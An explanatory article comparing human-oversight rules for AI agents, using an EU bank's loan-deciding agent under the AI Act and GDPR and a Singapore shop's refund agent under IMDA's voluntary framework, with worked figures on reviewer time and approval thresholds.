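Suppose a bank in the EU uses an agent to read loan applications, estimate whether each applicant will repay and decide whether to lend. The AI Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. From December 2027, the agent's provider will have to make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the agent. Article 26 of the Act will require the bank to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

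The GDPR applies to the bank today and seems to leave it two designs. A loan officer can decide each application, using the agent's work but with a real chance of reaching a different answer. Or the agent can decide alone, if one of the three exceptions covers it and applicants can ask for a person to look again. (Whether automated lending is "necessary" for a contract is a hard legal question, so many banks would probably rely on consent or on a national law.)

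It isn't clear that the second design protects applicants less. An officer who reviews all 200 applications in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each. If the agent decides alone and ten applicants ask for a review, she has 48 minutes for each of those. But the second design helps only people who know they can complain and take the trouble to do it. An applicant who was wrongly refused may go to another bank instead.

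Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each loan, so it leaves the choice between these designs open. But it does require more than a complaints desk. If the agent starts refusing everyone from one town, for example, someone at the bank must be able to notice and stop it.

### The refund agent in Singapore

Far fewer rules apply to the shop's refund agent. In the EU, paying refunds isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and refusing a customer an $80 refund for a lamp is unlikely to affect her significantly enough for the GDPR's limits on automated decisions to apply. A shop in Singapore could follow IMDA's framework voluntarily.

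Following IMDA's list of approval points literally would stop the agent too often, because its examples of irreversible actions include sending communications and making payments. Suppose the agent sends 300 emails and pays 40 refunds a day. At 16 seconds each, the median for the shortest prompt in the display experiment, an employee would need about an hour and a half to approve all 340. If she approves only the five refunds above $200, she needs less than two minutes. IMDA also describes having a person approve only critical steps, such as payments above a set amount, and the shop could reasonably choose that, though the $200 threshold is the shop's own figure.

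| Choice | Loan agent in the EU | Refund agent under IMDA's framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent may do | The bank decides, in proportion to the risk | The shop decides; IMDA advises the fewest tools possible |
| Whether a person approves first | Depends on the design and on the GDPR's exceptions | The shop decides; IMDA advises it for high-stakes and irreversible actions |
| Ability to override and stop | Required from December 2027 | Advised |
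| Reviewer's authority to disagree | Required | The shop decides |
| Time to answer the agent | The bank decides | The shop decides; IMDA advises tracking it |
| Share of bad decisions caught | No minimum | No minimum; IMDA advises audits |

### Deadlines and minimum catch rates

Under the GDPR, a company that receives a request under Article 22 has a month to tell the person what it has done about it, and can extend this by two months in complex cases. This deadline is for answering a customer and would be far too slow for stopping an agent that is paying out money by mistake.

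Regulators can set much shorter times when they know the task, such as the ten seconds that drivers of automated cars normally get to take over. Article 14 covers systems as different as medical devices and hiring software, so no single number would suit them all. Technical standards for one type of system could be more precise, but Sirkkavaara's impression in spring 2026 was that the European standards in preparation still focused on models rather than on what agents do.

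A rule setting a minimum catch rate would be harder to write. It would also need a limit on false blocks and agreement on which loans were bad, and some loans turn out to be bad only years later. Pan argues that no single formula can show whether a checkpoint works. He also thinks a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes, as long as the bank can explain which risk the checkpoint controls.

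Regulators could instead require companies to measure their reviewers' performance and disclose the results, without setting a pass mark. This is close to Green's demand that agencies show their oversight works before they rely on it. A bank could test its officers by slipping unsound applications into their normal work. The test cases would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, but the bank would have an incentive to choose easier ones, so somebody else should probably pick them.
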